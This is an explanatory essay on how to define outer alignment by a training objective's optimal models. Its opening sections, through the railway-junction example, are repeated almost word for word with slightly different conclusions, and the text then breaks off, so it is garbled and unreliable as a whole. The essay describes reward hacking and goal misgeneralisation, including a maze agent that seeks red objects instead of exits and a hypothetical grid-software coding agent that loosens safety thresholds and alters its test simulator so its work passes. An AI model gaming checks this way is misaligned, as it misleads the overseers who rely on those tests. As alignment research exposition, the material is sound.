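# Defining outer alignment by a training objective's optimum: all optimal models, some optimal model, or the optimum with unlimited data

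## Judging an objective by its best-scoring models

*Outer alignment* is a term from AI safety research for a property of training objectives, the functions that score a machine-learning model during training. Loosely, an objective is outer aligned when a model scores well on it by doing what its designers want. In 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested judging an objective only by the models with the best possible score, and calling it outer aligned if those models are aligned. But several models can share the best score, and every score depends on the data used to compute it. Two people who accept Hubinger's suggestion can therefore still disagree about an objective, either because one requires all the best models to be aligned and the other requires only one, or because they compute the scores on different data.

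### Losses, rewards and the best score

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the basics with photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a map from those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The map has adjustable numbers called parameters. A *loss function* measures how far the map's answers on the training pictures are from the right ones, and training means adjusting the parameters to make the loss small. Engineers set aside some pictures for testing, because a map could get a perfect loss by memorising the training pictures and still misclassify new ones.

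When a system takes a series of actions, as a robot does, engineers usually use a *reward* and try to make it large. The system's *policy* gives the probability that it takes each action in each state of the environment. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, put all of this into one form. Take a set of candidate models, a distribution D that fixes how often each input x occurs, and a loss ℓ(M, x) for model M on input x. The overall loss is an average:

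L(M) = average of ℓ(M, x) over inputs x drawn from D

This covers a language model learning to predict text, the same model learning from labelled answers, and reinforcement learning, where the loss is the expected reward with its sign flipped. The set of candidates is the *model class*, 𝓜. The *optimal set* contains every model in the class that no other model beats:

Opt(L) = {M ∈ 𝓜 : L(M) ≤ L(M′) for every M′ ∈ 𝓜}

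A model's being optimal guarantees nothing about matters that the loss leaves out. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift a little left or right, and a model can lower its loss by predicting that drift more exactly. Rare hazards barely affect the average loss. So a model that is slightly better on wide roads but assigns a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle can have a lower loss than a model that avoids the obstacle. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that such failures can persist with no estimation or optimisation error, that is, even when the engineers have unlimited data and find the true minimum.

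### The outer and inner problems

The word "outer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which is about a different concern, trained models that are themselves optimisers. Such a model searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on some criterion inside it. The paper calls the criterion that engineers train on the *base objective* and the criterion inside the model the *mesa-objective* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above).

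An agent can learn a different goal from the one its engineers intended without anyone noticing. In one toy example, engineers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn exactly the same reward in training. In a new maze with blue doors and some red objects, the trained agent may navigate competently to a red object instead of a door.

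That is a failure of *inner alignment*, because the agent's goal does not match the reward. *Outer alignment* concerns whether the reward matches what the designers wanted. The reward in the maze was fine if they wanted the agent to reach doors, but if they wanted it to leave the building, and some of the doors open onto cupboards, the reward was wrong before training began. Strictly, a model that does no internal search has no mesa-objective and therefore no inner alignment problem, though later writers, including Hubinger, often use "inner alignment" for anything that goes wrong between the loss and the trained model.

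Hubinger and colleagues described outer alignment as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". This is a good label for a research problem, but it isn't yet a definition, because it uses the word "aligning" without defining it. Hubinger conceded this the following year.

### Why not require the loss to equal the goal?

The obvious repair is to demand equality. Write U for the designers' goal, as a function that gives every outcome a value, and R for the reward. Then R is aligned if

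R = αU + β, for some constants α > 0 and β

The constants don't affect choices between outcomes or between gambles over outcomes, a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern. For example, doubling every value or adding ten to every value leaves these choices unchanged.

Hubinger thought anything like this would be nearly impossible to achieve. It also demands much more than is needed to pick out good behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly how far one can change a reward function before various things derived from it change. To keep every preference between gambles over whole courses of action, one may only scale and shift the total rewards, as in the formula above. To keep the same set of optimal policies, it is enough that the best actions in each state stay best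 and all the others stay worse, by any amount. A reward function that ranks mediocre policies wrongly therefore fails the equality test but may still have the right optimal policies.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that whether it is enough for an agent's values to nearly equal human values depends heavily on where the two differ. They assume a finite world in which people value some states more than others and consider no state perfect. They also assume that training guarantees that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a given fraction of the states. If that fraction allows even one error, some agent that meets the guarantee is catastrophic, meaning that with enough optimising power it drives human value to its minimum.

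Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, so there are four possible states. People value three of the states at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent assigns the same values to the first three but values the crash at 1.0.

That looks like an argument for insisting on exact equality, but I think it points somewhere else.

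## Judging an objective by its best-scoring models

In AI safety research, *outer alignment* is a property of training objectives, the functions that score a machine-learning model during training. Loosely, an objective is outer aligned when a model scores well on it by doing what its designers want. To make this precise, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger suggested in 2020 looking only at the models with the best possible score and calling the objective outer aligned if those models are aligned. But several models can share the best score, and every score depends on the data used to compute it. Two people who accept Hubinger's suggestion can therefore still disagree about whether a given objective is outer aligned, because one wants all the best models to be aligned and the other wants only one, or because they measure "best" on different data.

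### Losses, rewards and the best score

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the basics with photographs of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers, and the task is to find a map from those numbers to 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. The map has adjustable numbers called parameters. A *loss function* measures how far the map's answers on the training pictures are from the right ones, and training means adjusting the parameters to make the loss small. Engineers keep some pictures out of training to test the map, because it could get a perfect loss by memorising the training pictures and still misclassify new ones.

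For a system that takes a series of actions, such as a robot, engineers usually try to maximize a *reward*. The system's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state of the environment. An optimal policy has the highest expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, put all of this into one form. Take a set of candidate models, a distribution D that fixes how often each input x occurs, and a loss ℓ(M, x) for model M on input x. The overall loss is an average:

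L(M) = average of ℓ(M, x) over inputs x drawn from D

This covers a language model learning to predict text, the same model learning from labelled answers, and reinforcement learning, where the loss is the expected reward with its sign flipped. The set of candidates is the *model class*, 𝓜. The *optimal set* contains every model in the class that no other model beats:

Opt(L) = {M ∈ 𝓜 : L(M) ≤ L(M′) for every M′ ∈ 𝓜}

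A model in the optimal set can still fail in ways that the loss doesn't capture. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a self-driving car that learns to imitate human drivers. On a wide road, people drift slightly left or right, and a model can lower its loss by predicting that drift more accurately. Rare hazards barely affect the average loss, so a model that is slightly better on wide roads but gives a 50% probability to hitting a rare obstacle can have a lower loss than a model that avoids the obstacle. Such failures can persist even with no estimation or optimisation error, that is, when the engineers have unlimited data and find the true minimum.

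### The outer and inner problems

The word "outer" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, who were mainly worried about a different problem, trained models that are themselves optimisers. Such a model searches through possible plans or outputs for ones that score high on some criterion inside it. Hubinger and colleagues called the criterion that engineers train on the *base objective* and the criterion inside the model the *mesa-objective* ("mesa" as the opposite of "meta", below instead of above).

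An agent's goal can differ from the intended one without anyone noticing. In a toy example, engineers reward an agent for reaching a door in a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things therefore earn the same reward. If the trained agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may competently navigate to a red object instead of a door.

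That is a failure of *inner alignment*: the agent's goal does not match the reward. *Outer alignment* is about whether the reward matches what the designers wanted. The reward in the maze was fine if they wanted the agent to reach doors, but if they wanted it to leave the building and some of the doors open onto cupboards, the reward was wrong before training began. A model that does no internal search has no mesa-objective, so strictly it has no inner alignment problem, though later writers, including Hubinger, often use "inner alignment" for anything that goes wrong between the loss and the trained model.

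Hubinger and colleagues described outer alignment as "aligning the specified loss function with the intended goal". This is a good label for a research problem, but it isn't yet a definition because it uses "aligning", the word that needs defining. Hubinger conceded this the following year.

### Why not require the loss to equal the goal?

The obvious repair is to demand equality. Write U for the designers' goal, as a function that gives every outcome a value, and R for the reward. Then R is aligned if

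R = αU + β, for some constants α > 0 and β

The constants are harmless because doubling every value, or adding ten to every value, doesn't change any choice between outcomes or between gambles over outcomes. This is a classical result of von Neumann and Morgenstern.

Hubinger thought that anything like this would be nearly impossible to achieve. It also demands much more than is needed to pick out good behaviour. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out how much a reward function can change without altering various things derived from it. To preserve every preference between gambles over whole courses of action, one may only scale and shift the total reward of each course, as in the formula above. To preserve the set of optimal policies, it is enough that the best actions in each state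 stay best and all the others stay worse, by any amount. A reward function that ranks mediocre policies wrongly therefore fails the equality test but may still have the right optimal policies.

An agent whose values nearly equal human values can still be catastrophic, as Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) show in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. They assume a finite world in which people value some states more than others and consider no state perfect. They also assume that training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from human values in at most a certain fraction of the states. If that fraction allows even one error, some agent that meets the guarantee will drive human value to its minimum when given enough optimising power. Their example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches, which has four possible states. People value three of the states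 at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, a crash, at 0. The agent values the first three exactly as people do but values the crash at 1.0.

All the damage came from the highest of the four values, so this is a weaker argument for insisting on exact equality than it seems. Checking which state the agent values most would have revealed the crash immediately, and checking the other three values would have added nothing useful.

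Two rewards can share a best policy and still rank other policies differently. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a stand-in reward and the true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. They prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards avoid this only if they rank every policy identically or one of them is constant. In their example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, so it has eight deterministic policies. Suppose the rooms are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 3, and the stand-in gives 1 for each. The pair is hackable because the stand-in ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, although the kitchen alone is truly worth more (3 against 2.5). Cleaning all three rooms is still the best policy under both rewards.

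Suppose every room is truly worth 1, and the stand-in reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This pair of rewards is unhackable on the eight policies. But the policy that cleans all three rooms ties for the best stand-in score with the one that leaves the kitchen dirty. So a reward can be safe to increase and still have a bad policy among its best, and it can be unsafe to increase even when all its best policies are good.

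### Judging the loss without the trained model

A loss could instead be called aligned if training on it produces an aligned model. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger used small mazes with a green arrow at the exit to explain the problem with this definition. A model that heads for the exit and a model that heads for the arrow behave identically in training, so they have the same loss. Which one training produces depends on the *inductive biases* of the training process, its tendency to favour some solutions over others that score equally well. Those biases come from the architecture and the training method, so the same loss would count as aligned when used to train one kind of network and misaligned when used to train another. The definition may be right for judging a whole training setup, but it doesn't describe a property of the loss itself.

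Hubinger's practical reason for wanting such a property was that losses stay in use longer than methods. For example, researchers kept training image classifiers as residual networks replaced plain convolutional ones. Work on a good loss should therefore remain useful after changes that make a trick for one architecture obsolete.

The 2020 proposal was therefore to consider only the optimal models and check whether they are at least trying to do what people want. This doesn't require specifying a training method, or that the loss and the goal agree for models short of the optimum. Hubinger knew that real training never quite reaches the optimum, but the defence was that a loss whose optimum is aligned is less vulnerable to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people optimize hard for it.

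Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, would rather not judge whether loss functions are aligned at all. In *Four usages of "loss" in AI*, Turner argues that talk of "aligned" loss functions encourages bad habits of thought at best and is nonsensical at worst. Turner would instead describe how the agent should think and act, and then explain why training on a given loss would produce such an agent. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, Turner adds that a loss need not directly reflect what its designers want, because what matters is how it shapes the model. That seems correct. A loss with a terrible optimum might still train a good model in practice, but a definition that considers only the optimum will count that loss as a failure because it ignores the training method.

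### Four choices

"The best models are aligned" still leaves four things open.

Which models are optimal depends on the model class, 𝓜. Hubinger took 𝓜 to be the set of all functions from inputs to outputs, admitting that this was far too large but keeping it for its generality. If 𝓜 contains only networks of a fixed size, the lowest achievable loss may be higher, and different models may achieve it. It also matters whether the loss depends only on outputs. When engineers add a penalty on large parameters, two models that behave identically can get different scores instead of tying.

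Whether an objective counts as outer aligned can also depend on whether all of its optimal policies must be good or only one. The robot with the dirty kitchen is the typical case. Someone who requires all the optimal policies to be good rejects the stand-in reward, while someone who requires only one accepts it.

Which models score best depends just as much on the data. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua mention a cow detector trained and tested on cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. The detector can be among the best-scoring models when the data include only fields, but not once they include beaches.

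Christiano (2018), in *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, calls an AI aligned if it is trying to do what its operator wants. An assistant who buys you apples because they believe you like them is aligned in this sense, even if you prefer oranges. So is an assistant who misreads an instruction, overlooks a side effect, or builds an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. The usual name for this is *intent alignment*. An agent is *impact aligned* if it takes no action that people would judge bad or dangerous. The assistant who built the unaligned AI is intent aligned but fails badly at impact alignment. A system with bad motives and no opportunity to act on them is impact aligned but not intent aligned.

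Christiano admits that a machine's intentions are hard to define precisely. We can't infer them from the training objective alone. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that humans have an incentive to maximise it. Later in 2020, Hubinger tried to define intent through impact, by identifying the objective that an agent's behaviour appears to pursue and asking whether an agent that pursued it without mistakes would be impact aligned. This assumes that behaviour identifies a single objective, but Skalse and colleagues show in their work on invariance that many reward functions fit an optimal policy, even with unlimited observation of it.

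Write A for the set of aligned models in 𝓜, on whichever of the two readings. The conditions that people have proposed are then short:

- All-optima condition: Opt(L) ≠ ∅ and Opt(L) ⊆ A. There is at least one best model, and every best model is aligned.
- Some-optimum condition: Opt(L) ∩ A ≠ ∅. At least one best model is aligned.
- Unlimited-data condition: Opt∞(L) ⊆ A, where Opt∞(L) is the set of models that are optimal given perfect training and infinite data.

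The clause Opt(L) ≠ ∅ excludes objectives that have no best model because another model always scores slightly better. Without the clause, such an objective would vacuously count as outer aligned.

### A three-input example

These conditions can give different results even in a very small case. There are three possible inputs, a, b and c. In training, a and b occur equally often and c never occurs. In use, all three occur. Each input has one good answer (G) and one harmful answer (H), and a model is a choice of answer for each input, so the model class has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 members. GGH, for instance, gives the good answer on a and b and the harmful answer on c.

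Three objectives score these models. The *correct* objective adds one point of loss for a harmful answer on a and one for a harmful answer on b. The *mislabelled* objective treats a the same way, but the labels on b are swapped, so it adds a point for the good answer on b instead. The *constant* objective gives every model a loss of 0.

| Model (answers on a, b, c) | Correct | Mislabelled | Constant |
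|---|---|---|---|
| GGG | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GGH | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GHG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GHH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HGG | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| HGH | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| HHG | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| HHH | 2 | 1 | 0 |

On the impact reading, A contains only GGG, because every other model gives a harmful answer somewhere in use. On the intent reading, the table isn't enough to determine what A contains, because it lists only answers, and two networks with quite different aims could produce the same row.

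## Requiring every optimal model to be aligned

In 2020, Hubinger used the strictest quantifier, calling a loss function *outer aligned at optimum* if all the models that perform optimally on it are at least trying to do what people want. This is the all-optima condition on the intent reading, except that it doesn't require an optimal model to exist. One reader asked why the definition said "trying", since a literally optimal model would surely succeed. Hubinger had in mind losses that reward imitating people, and a perfect imitation would include their honest mistakes.

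### Wentworth's argument

The main reason to insist on "all" is an argument that the alignment researcher John Wentworth (2020) published in October of that year, in *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. It concerns policies and their expected reward in training:

1. Suppose that every policy with the highest expected reward is aligned.
2. Suppose that training nevertheless produces a misaligned policy, π.
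3. If π has the highest expected reward, then one of the best policies is misaligned, which contradicts step 1.
4. So some other policy has a higher expected reward than π, and the training process failed to find it.

Given step 1, then, a misaligned result can only come from imperfect optimisation.

The argument fails if step 1 establishes only that *some* best policy is aligned, because π could then tie with it. The cleaning robot that leaves the kitchen dirty is such a case, because its training could have been perfect. A perfect optimiser may return any optimal policy, so the result is certain to be aligned only if every optimal policy is. Getting the same guarantee from a weaker condition requires knowing how the training process breaks ties, and Hubinger wanted a definition that did not depend on the training process.

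Wentworth's examples treat evolution as the training process and reproductive fitness in the ancestral environment as the reward. Ancestral humans who would have wanted birth control pills were as fit as those who wouldn't, because there were no pills. Evolution could have optimised perfectly and still produced people who use them today, so Wentworth classes birth control as an outer alignment failure. Masturbation was always available and presumably reduced fitness a little. A perfect optimiser would have eliminated it, so it counts as an inner failure. One commenter doubted that it reduced fitness, since it might clear out old sperm cells and so improve the health of later children. If so, masturbation is a bad example of an inner failure, but the argument doesn't depend on that example.

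Greedy genes, as Wentworth calls them, may be a better example of imperfect optimisation. In sexual reproduction, a child normally inherits a parent's gene variants at random. Some variants raise their own chances of being inherited, and they can persist even if they make the organism somewhat less fit. Wentworth thinks a true inner alignment failure would look like this, with something inside the model exploiting a weakness in the search that produced the model.

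Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument turns practically every problem into an outer alignment problem. He argued that most plausible disasters involve an AI that gains access to capabilities it didn't have in training, and that engineers cannot simulate all of these in advance. In another commenter's extreme example, every training input has a 0 added to it, every input in deployment has a 1 added, and nothing else changes. A model can behave well on inputs with a 0 and badly on inputs with a 1 without losing any reward, so the objective fails the requirement that every optimal model be aligned.

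Wentworth later added an update that treats the problem of unfamiliar inputs separately:

outer alignment + no generalisation error + full optimisation ⇒ alignment

In this version, outer alignment no longer has to cover everything that could go wrong after training. In any case, Hubinger had meant the optimum over all data, not just the training data, and that reading changes many of the verdicts below.

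### Formal versions of the condition

Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, wanted a kind of driving test for robots, a short set of questions that would establish whether a robot shares a person's values. They assume that the robot is rational, meaning that it takes only actions that are optimal for its own reward function R′. Write R for the person's reward function and OPT for the set of optimal policies. The robot is exactly aligned in a given environment if

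OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R)

This is the all-optima condition with a demanding idea of "aligned", since a policy counts only if the person could not do better.

The direction of the containment matters. Suppose a person likes the coast road and the inland road equally, while the robot's reward is higher for the coast road. The robot is aligned although the two rewards differ, because its only optimal route is also optimal for the person. Now suppose the person insists on the coast road, while the robot's reward is the same for both. The robot might take the coast road on every test drive, but the containment fails because the inland road is also optimal for the robot.

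Brown and colleagues point out that the person's preferred policy being optimal under R′ is necessary but not sufficient for R′ to be aligned. When rewards are weighted sums of known features, the rewards that meet this condition form a region with flat sides in the space of weights. On the boundary of this region, the person's policy ties with other policies that may be worse. Removing the boundary rewards that make a worse policy optimal leaves exactly the aligned rewards.

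In that setting, bad ties are rare, and a small change to the weights will usually break them, for better or worse. Ties are much more common when engineers train a flexible model on a finite data set, because the loss does not depend on what the model does with inputs outside that set.

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines misspecified rewards in terms of what a person expects the robot to do. An expectation limits how often the robot visits certain states, and can require that it never visit them. The person considers a reward function good enough if every policy they think the robot might choose would meet all their expectations. But the person may be wrong about the robot or its surroundings. A reward is *misspecified* if at least one policy that is optimal in the robot's actual situation violates at least one expectation.

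In their example, an agent starts in a state with two switches. One switch takes it to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, and it can't act after reaching either. A supervisor who has confused the switches chooses a reward that makes the agent press the wrong one. No reward would both satisfy this supervisor and lead the agent to safety, because the supervisor mistakenly expects any reward that leads to the safe state to lead to the unsafe one.

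This depends on the example attaching rewards to actions, where the only actions are pressing one switch or the other. A reward for *being* in the safe state would work whichever switch led there. Still, the example shows that whether a reward meets the all-optima condition also depends on the environment. The supervisor's reward would have met the condition if the switches had been wired as the supervisor believed.

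### A single bad tie

In the three-input example from the previous section, all three objectives fail on the impact reading when only the training inputs, a and b, count. The correct objective has two best models, GGG and GGH, and GGH gives a harmful answer on c. The mislabelled objective's best models are GHG and GHH, which both give a harmful answer on b. Under the constant objective, all eight models are best. The condition therefore doesn't distinguish correct labels from wrong ones or from no labels.

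The same thing happens whenever 𝓜 contains all functions, the loss depends only on outputs, and some input outside the data has a possible harmful answer. If we change any optimal model's answer on that input to the harmful one, the loss stays the same. The altered model is therefore also optimal, and the objective fails because this definition requires every optimal model to be aligned.

Restricting the model class can change whether an objective passes. Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, asked whether the definition should strictly read "outer aligned at optimum with respect to some model class", and Hubinger agreed. If the networks in the three-input example are too small to distinguish b from c, they always give both the same kind of answer, and only GGG, GHH, HGG and HHH remain. The correct objective then has a single best model, GGG, so it passes. If the architecture instead always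 treats c in the opposite way to a, only GGH, GHH, HGG and HHG remain, and the correct objective fails because its only best model is GGH.

Wentworth's first reply to Ngo relied on a similar idea. Wentworth argued that training and deployment can differ as long as the architecture is robust to the relevant differences, as methods that learn causal structure are meant to be. In effect, this means choosing a model class in which no misaligned model ties for optimal. That may well be the right engineering strategy, but it gives up some of what Hubinger wanted from the definition, because an objective that passes only with one architecture may have to be judged again when engineers adopt the next one.

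Dai also asked whether the loss could depend on anything besides a model's outputs. Hubinger replied that every channel through which the model affects the world counts as an output. This definition is meant to exclude models that give the right answer while hacking the computer they run on.

### When no model is optimal

A classifier can have a loss that always improves and never reaches its limit. Take a model with one weight, w, and one training example, to whose correct label the model gives the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its *cross-entropy* loss, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of that probability:

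L(w) = log(1 + e^(−w))

The loss is about 0.31 at w = 1, 0.0067 at w = 5 and 0.000045 at w = 10. Increasing w always lowers the loss, so the optimal set is empty.

*The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) studies this situation in general for *linearly separable* data, where some linear classifier gets every example right. With cross-entropy and similar losses, the loss can get arbitrarily close to zero, but no finite weights make it zero. After t steps of gradient descent, the standard training method, the loss is roughly proportional to 1/t, and the weights grow without limit, roughly as log t.

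Without the clause Opt(L) ≠ ∅, such an objective passes even if someone has swapped all the labels, an exception that one commenter on Hubinger's definition mentioned in passing. Adding the clause makes the objective fail even with perfect labels, so the result doesn't depend on what the objective rewards in either case.

One remedy is to judge the model by the limit of training. The weights grow forever, but their direction converges, and the direction alone determines which label the classifier chooses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the direction as the meaningful object when there is no finite minimiser. With gradient descent, the limit is the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. But Soudry and colleagues stress that this limit is specific to gradient descent, and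 that other methods, such as the optimiser Adam, have different biases. Under this remedy, the verdict therefore depends on the training method again.

Engineers can also add a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.01w², the best weight in the example is about 2.8. The penalty gives a definite optimum, but for a different objective. A third option is to allow models that assign probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, as Hubinger did by taking 𝓜 to be all functions. The loss then reaches zero, but the class again contains models with every possible behavior outside the data. Each of these remedies has a drawback, and formal work often just assumes that an optimum exists.

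### Could any real objective pass?

One commenter on Wentworth's post thought it "pretty much impossible" to find an objective whose optimal policies are all aligned and all generalise to deployment. The argument about bad ties proves this for finite data and unrestricted models. It is less clear whether the condition is still practically impossible to meet when the objective covers every situation.

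Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that it nearly is for *consequentialist* objectives, an important kind that scores outcomes and ignores how the agent brought them about. They imagine a coding agent that maintains an electricity grid's software. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew of them, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance.

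Their theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe reward must contain about the designer's true preferences. Call the agent safe if its expected true reward is at least V†. Let q be a low benchmark, slightly above what a capable agent would achieve by pursuing an arbitrary reward. Let p be the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome is easiest to attain. Then

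information needed ≥ (1/p) × D(V†, q)

where D, a standard measure of the difference between two probabilities (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), grows as q approaches zero. Roughly, the designer has to identify a safe outcome, and then identify many more in case the first ones prove unattainable. Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them.

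The size of the bound depends heavily on such guesses. With V† = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p = one in a million, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes, which isn't prohibitive. The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so the agent can't infer one from another. A second version allows groups of outcomes to share a value, but the groups are still independent of one another. Human preferences have far more structure, and a reward that captured it might need much less information. The result also doesn't cover objectives that score actions directly, such as imitating a person. It is a serious warning about very capable agents that maximise outcomes, but it doesn't rule out an objective whose optimal models are all aligned.

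The all-optima condition is also stricter than avoiding catastrophe. Cross and colleagues have a second theorem for worlds in which people consider some states perfect. Suppose there are 100 states and people give 20 of them the highest possible value. An agent that is wrong about a single state might give that value to a terrible one. It then has 21 favourite states, one of them terrible, so the all-optima condition fails. But Cross and colleagues call an agent's values catastrophic only if optimising them hard enough leads to the worst outcome however the optimiser breaks ties. That requires the agent to be wrong about at least 21 states, because it must undervalue all 20 perfect ones and overvalue one of the worst.

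So an objective that fails the condition may be quite safe in practice, and the condition is a poor way to sort existing objectives into safe and dangerous ones. Its defenders can reply that it is still a useful target for designing new ones. Hubinger's case for it rests on the different ways Goodhart's law can operate. Sometimes a measure and a goal are correlated in ordinary cases but not at the extremes, and sometimes they are correlated without one causing the other. Hubinger argued that alignment at the optimum almost entirely rules out both problems, though a model that has not reached the optimum can still go wrong in other ways.

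Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, make this condition a constraint on reward design. Given an existing reward and a set of admissible policies, they look for a reward that differs as little as possible from the original while making every optimal or nearly optimal deterministic policy admissible. They also want the agent to perform well under the original reward, and they assume that the agent breaks ties in the worst way.

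Suppose, for instance, there is one state and two actions. The permitted action has a reward of 2, the forbidden one has a reward of 5, and the designer wants the permitted action to win by a margin of 1. The smallest sufficient change is to set the permitted action's reward to 4 and the forbidden one's to 3. Without the margin, there would be no smallest change, because the designer could always move both rewards closer to 3.5, but a tie at exactly 3.5 would break the rule.

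Banihashem and colleagues prove that a best design always exists in their finite setting if there is at least one admissible policy. But when actions affect future states, even approximating the best design is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always works. The designer must also know in advance which actions are admissible in which states, and that knowledge is most of what designers lack for a powerful AI in the open world. The result supports using the condition where people can list the forbidden actions, as in a factory or a warehouse, more than it supports hopes for a general objective.

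In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem*, Turner rejects this condition even as a target. He argues that human values are inner alignment failures relative to the brain's reward circuitry, because people come to care about things other than their own reward signals. Insisting on a perfect objective and a model that faithfully pursues it would rule out the only process known to have produced human-compatible values. This is a good reason not to require that every optimal model be aligned, but it is compatible with preferring an objective that meets the condition when one is available.

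Others would still judge an objective by its optimum but loosen the definition. *prediction can be outer aligned at optimum*, a later forum post, argues that a definition by which almost nothing is outer aligned is a bad one, and looks for a meaning of "optimal performance" under which some objectives would count as outer aligned. In the discussion of the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah was sceptical of the whole approach because it is so hard to specify what optimal performance means, especially which data it should be measured on. The commenter who thought perfect objectives practically impossible suggested instead requiring only that some of the optimal models be aligned.

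## Requiring only some optimal model to be aligned

The weaker condition comes from a comment on Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures*. The commenter thought designers could realistically find objectives for which at least one aligned policy is optimal. On this view, outer alignment fails when the best-scoring models are all misaligned, so training generally can't end in an aligned model. If an aligned model is among the best-scoring but the data push training towards a misaligned one, the failure is one of inner alignment.

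This partly answers Ngo's complaint that Wentworth's argument turns almost every problem into an outer one. If an AI misuses a capability that it never had in training, that now counts as an inner failure, provided that a model that wouldn't misuse it could have scored just as well.

### Mazes with red exits

The commenter compares two rewards in a version of the red-door maze where every exit is red in training but some exits elsewhere are other colours. One reward gives a point for reaching the exit, and the other for reaching a red object. The commenter counts the red-object reward as an outer alignment failure because it would not train the right behaviour for mazes with blue exits. The exit reward is outer aligned, even though training on it may still produce a model that seeks red objects.

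The scores show which data this verdict depends on. Suppose a run ends when the agent reaches the exit or touches a red object, and an agent looking for red objects stays still if there are none.

| Maze | Exit reward: exit-seeker | Exit reward: red-seeker | Red reward: exit-seeker | Red reward: red-seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red exit (training) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue exit, nothing red | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
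| Blue exit, red chair in a side passage | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the exit is the only red object in each training maze, each policy gets the same score from both rewards in training. The two rewards therefore have the same optimal set, so no condition on that set can distinguish them. Both meet the some-optimum condition, because the exit-seeker gets the maximum score under each.

The commenter's verdict on the red reward must therefore rely on other mazes. The red reward fails only when the data include something red that isn't the exit. A blue exit alone isn't enough, because if nothing in the maze is red, the red reward gives every policy 0 and the exit-seeker still ties for best.

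In the same thread, Ngo made a similar distinction based on behaviour instead of sets of models. Under this test, bad behaviour is an outer problem if it would have scored highly under the training reward or a natural generalisation of it. Walking to the red chair scores highly under the red reward but not under the exit reward, so the test gives the same verdicts as the commenter in both cases. Ngo reserved "inner" for cases where the agent is itself an optimiser and deliberately chose the behaviour to further its goals, and called the remaining cases robustness problems.

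### Changing the objective or the data

The commenter wanted the distinction to help designers decide whether to change the objective or the data. Under the exit reward, adding mazes with blue exits lowers the red-seeker's average score, so the exit-seeker remains optimal and the red-seeker does not. Under the red reward, adding blue exits alone changes nothing, and adding red chairs makes the exit-seeker suboptimal instead. Designers should therefore collect more varied mazes if they use the exit reward, but replace the reward if they use the red one. Applying the all-optima condition to the training mazes doesn't help them choose between these fixes, because it rejects both rewards.

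The commenter conceded that the right data for a good objective may be harder to find than another good objective that makes the aligned policy easier to learn. For instance, if every maze builder used red paint, it might be easier for engineers to penalise routes that depend on colour than to find a maze with a blue door. They would then have fixed an inner failure by changing the objective, which the commenter called "really counter intuitive".

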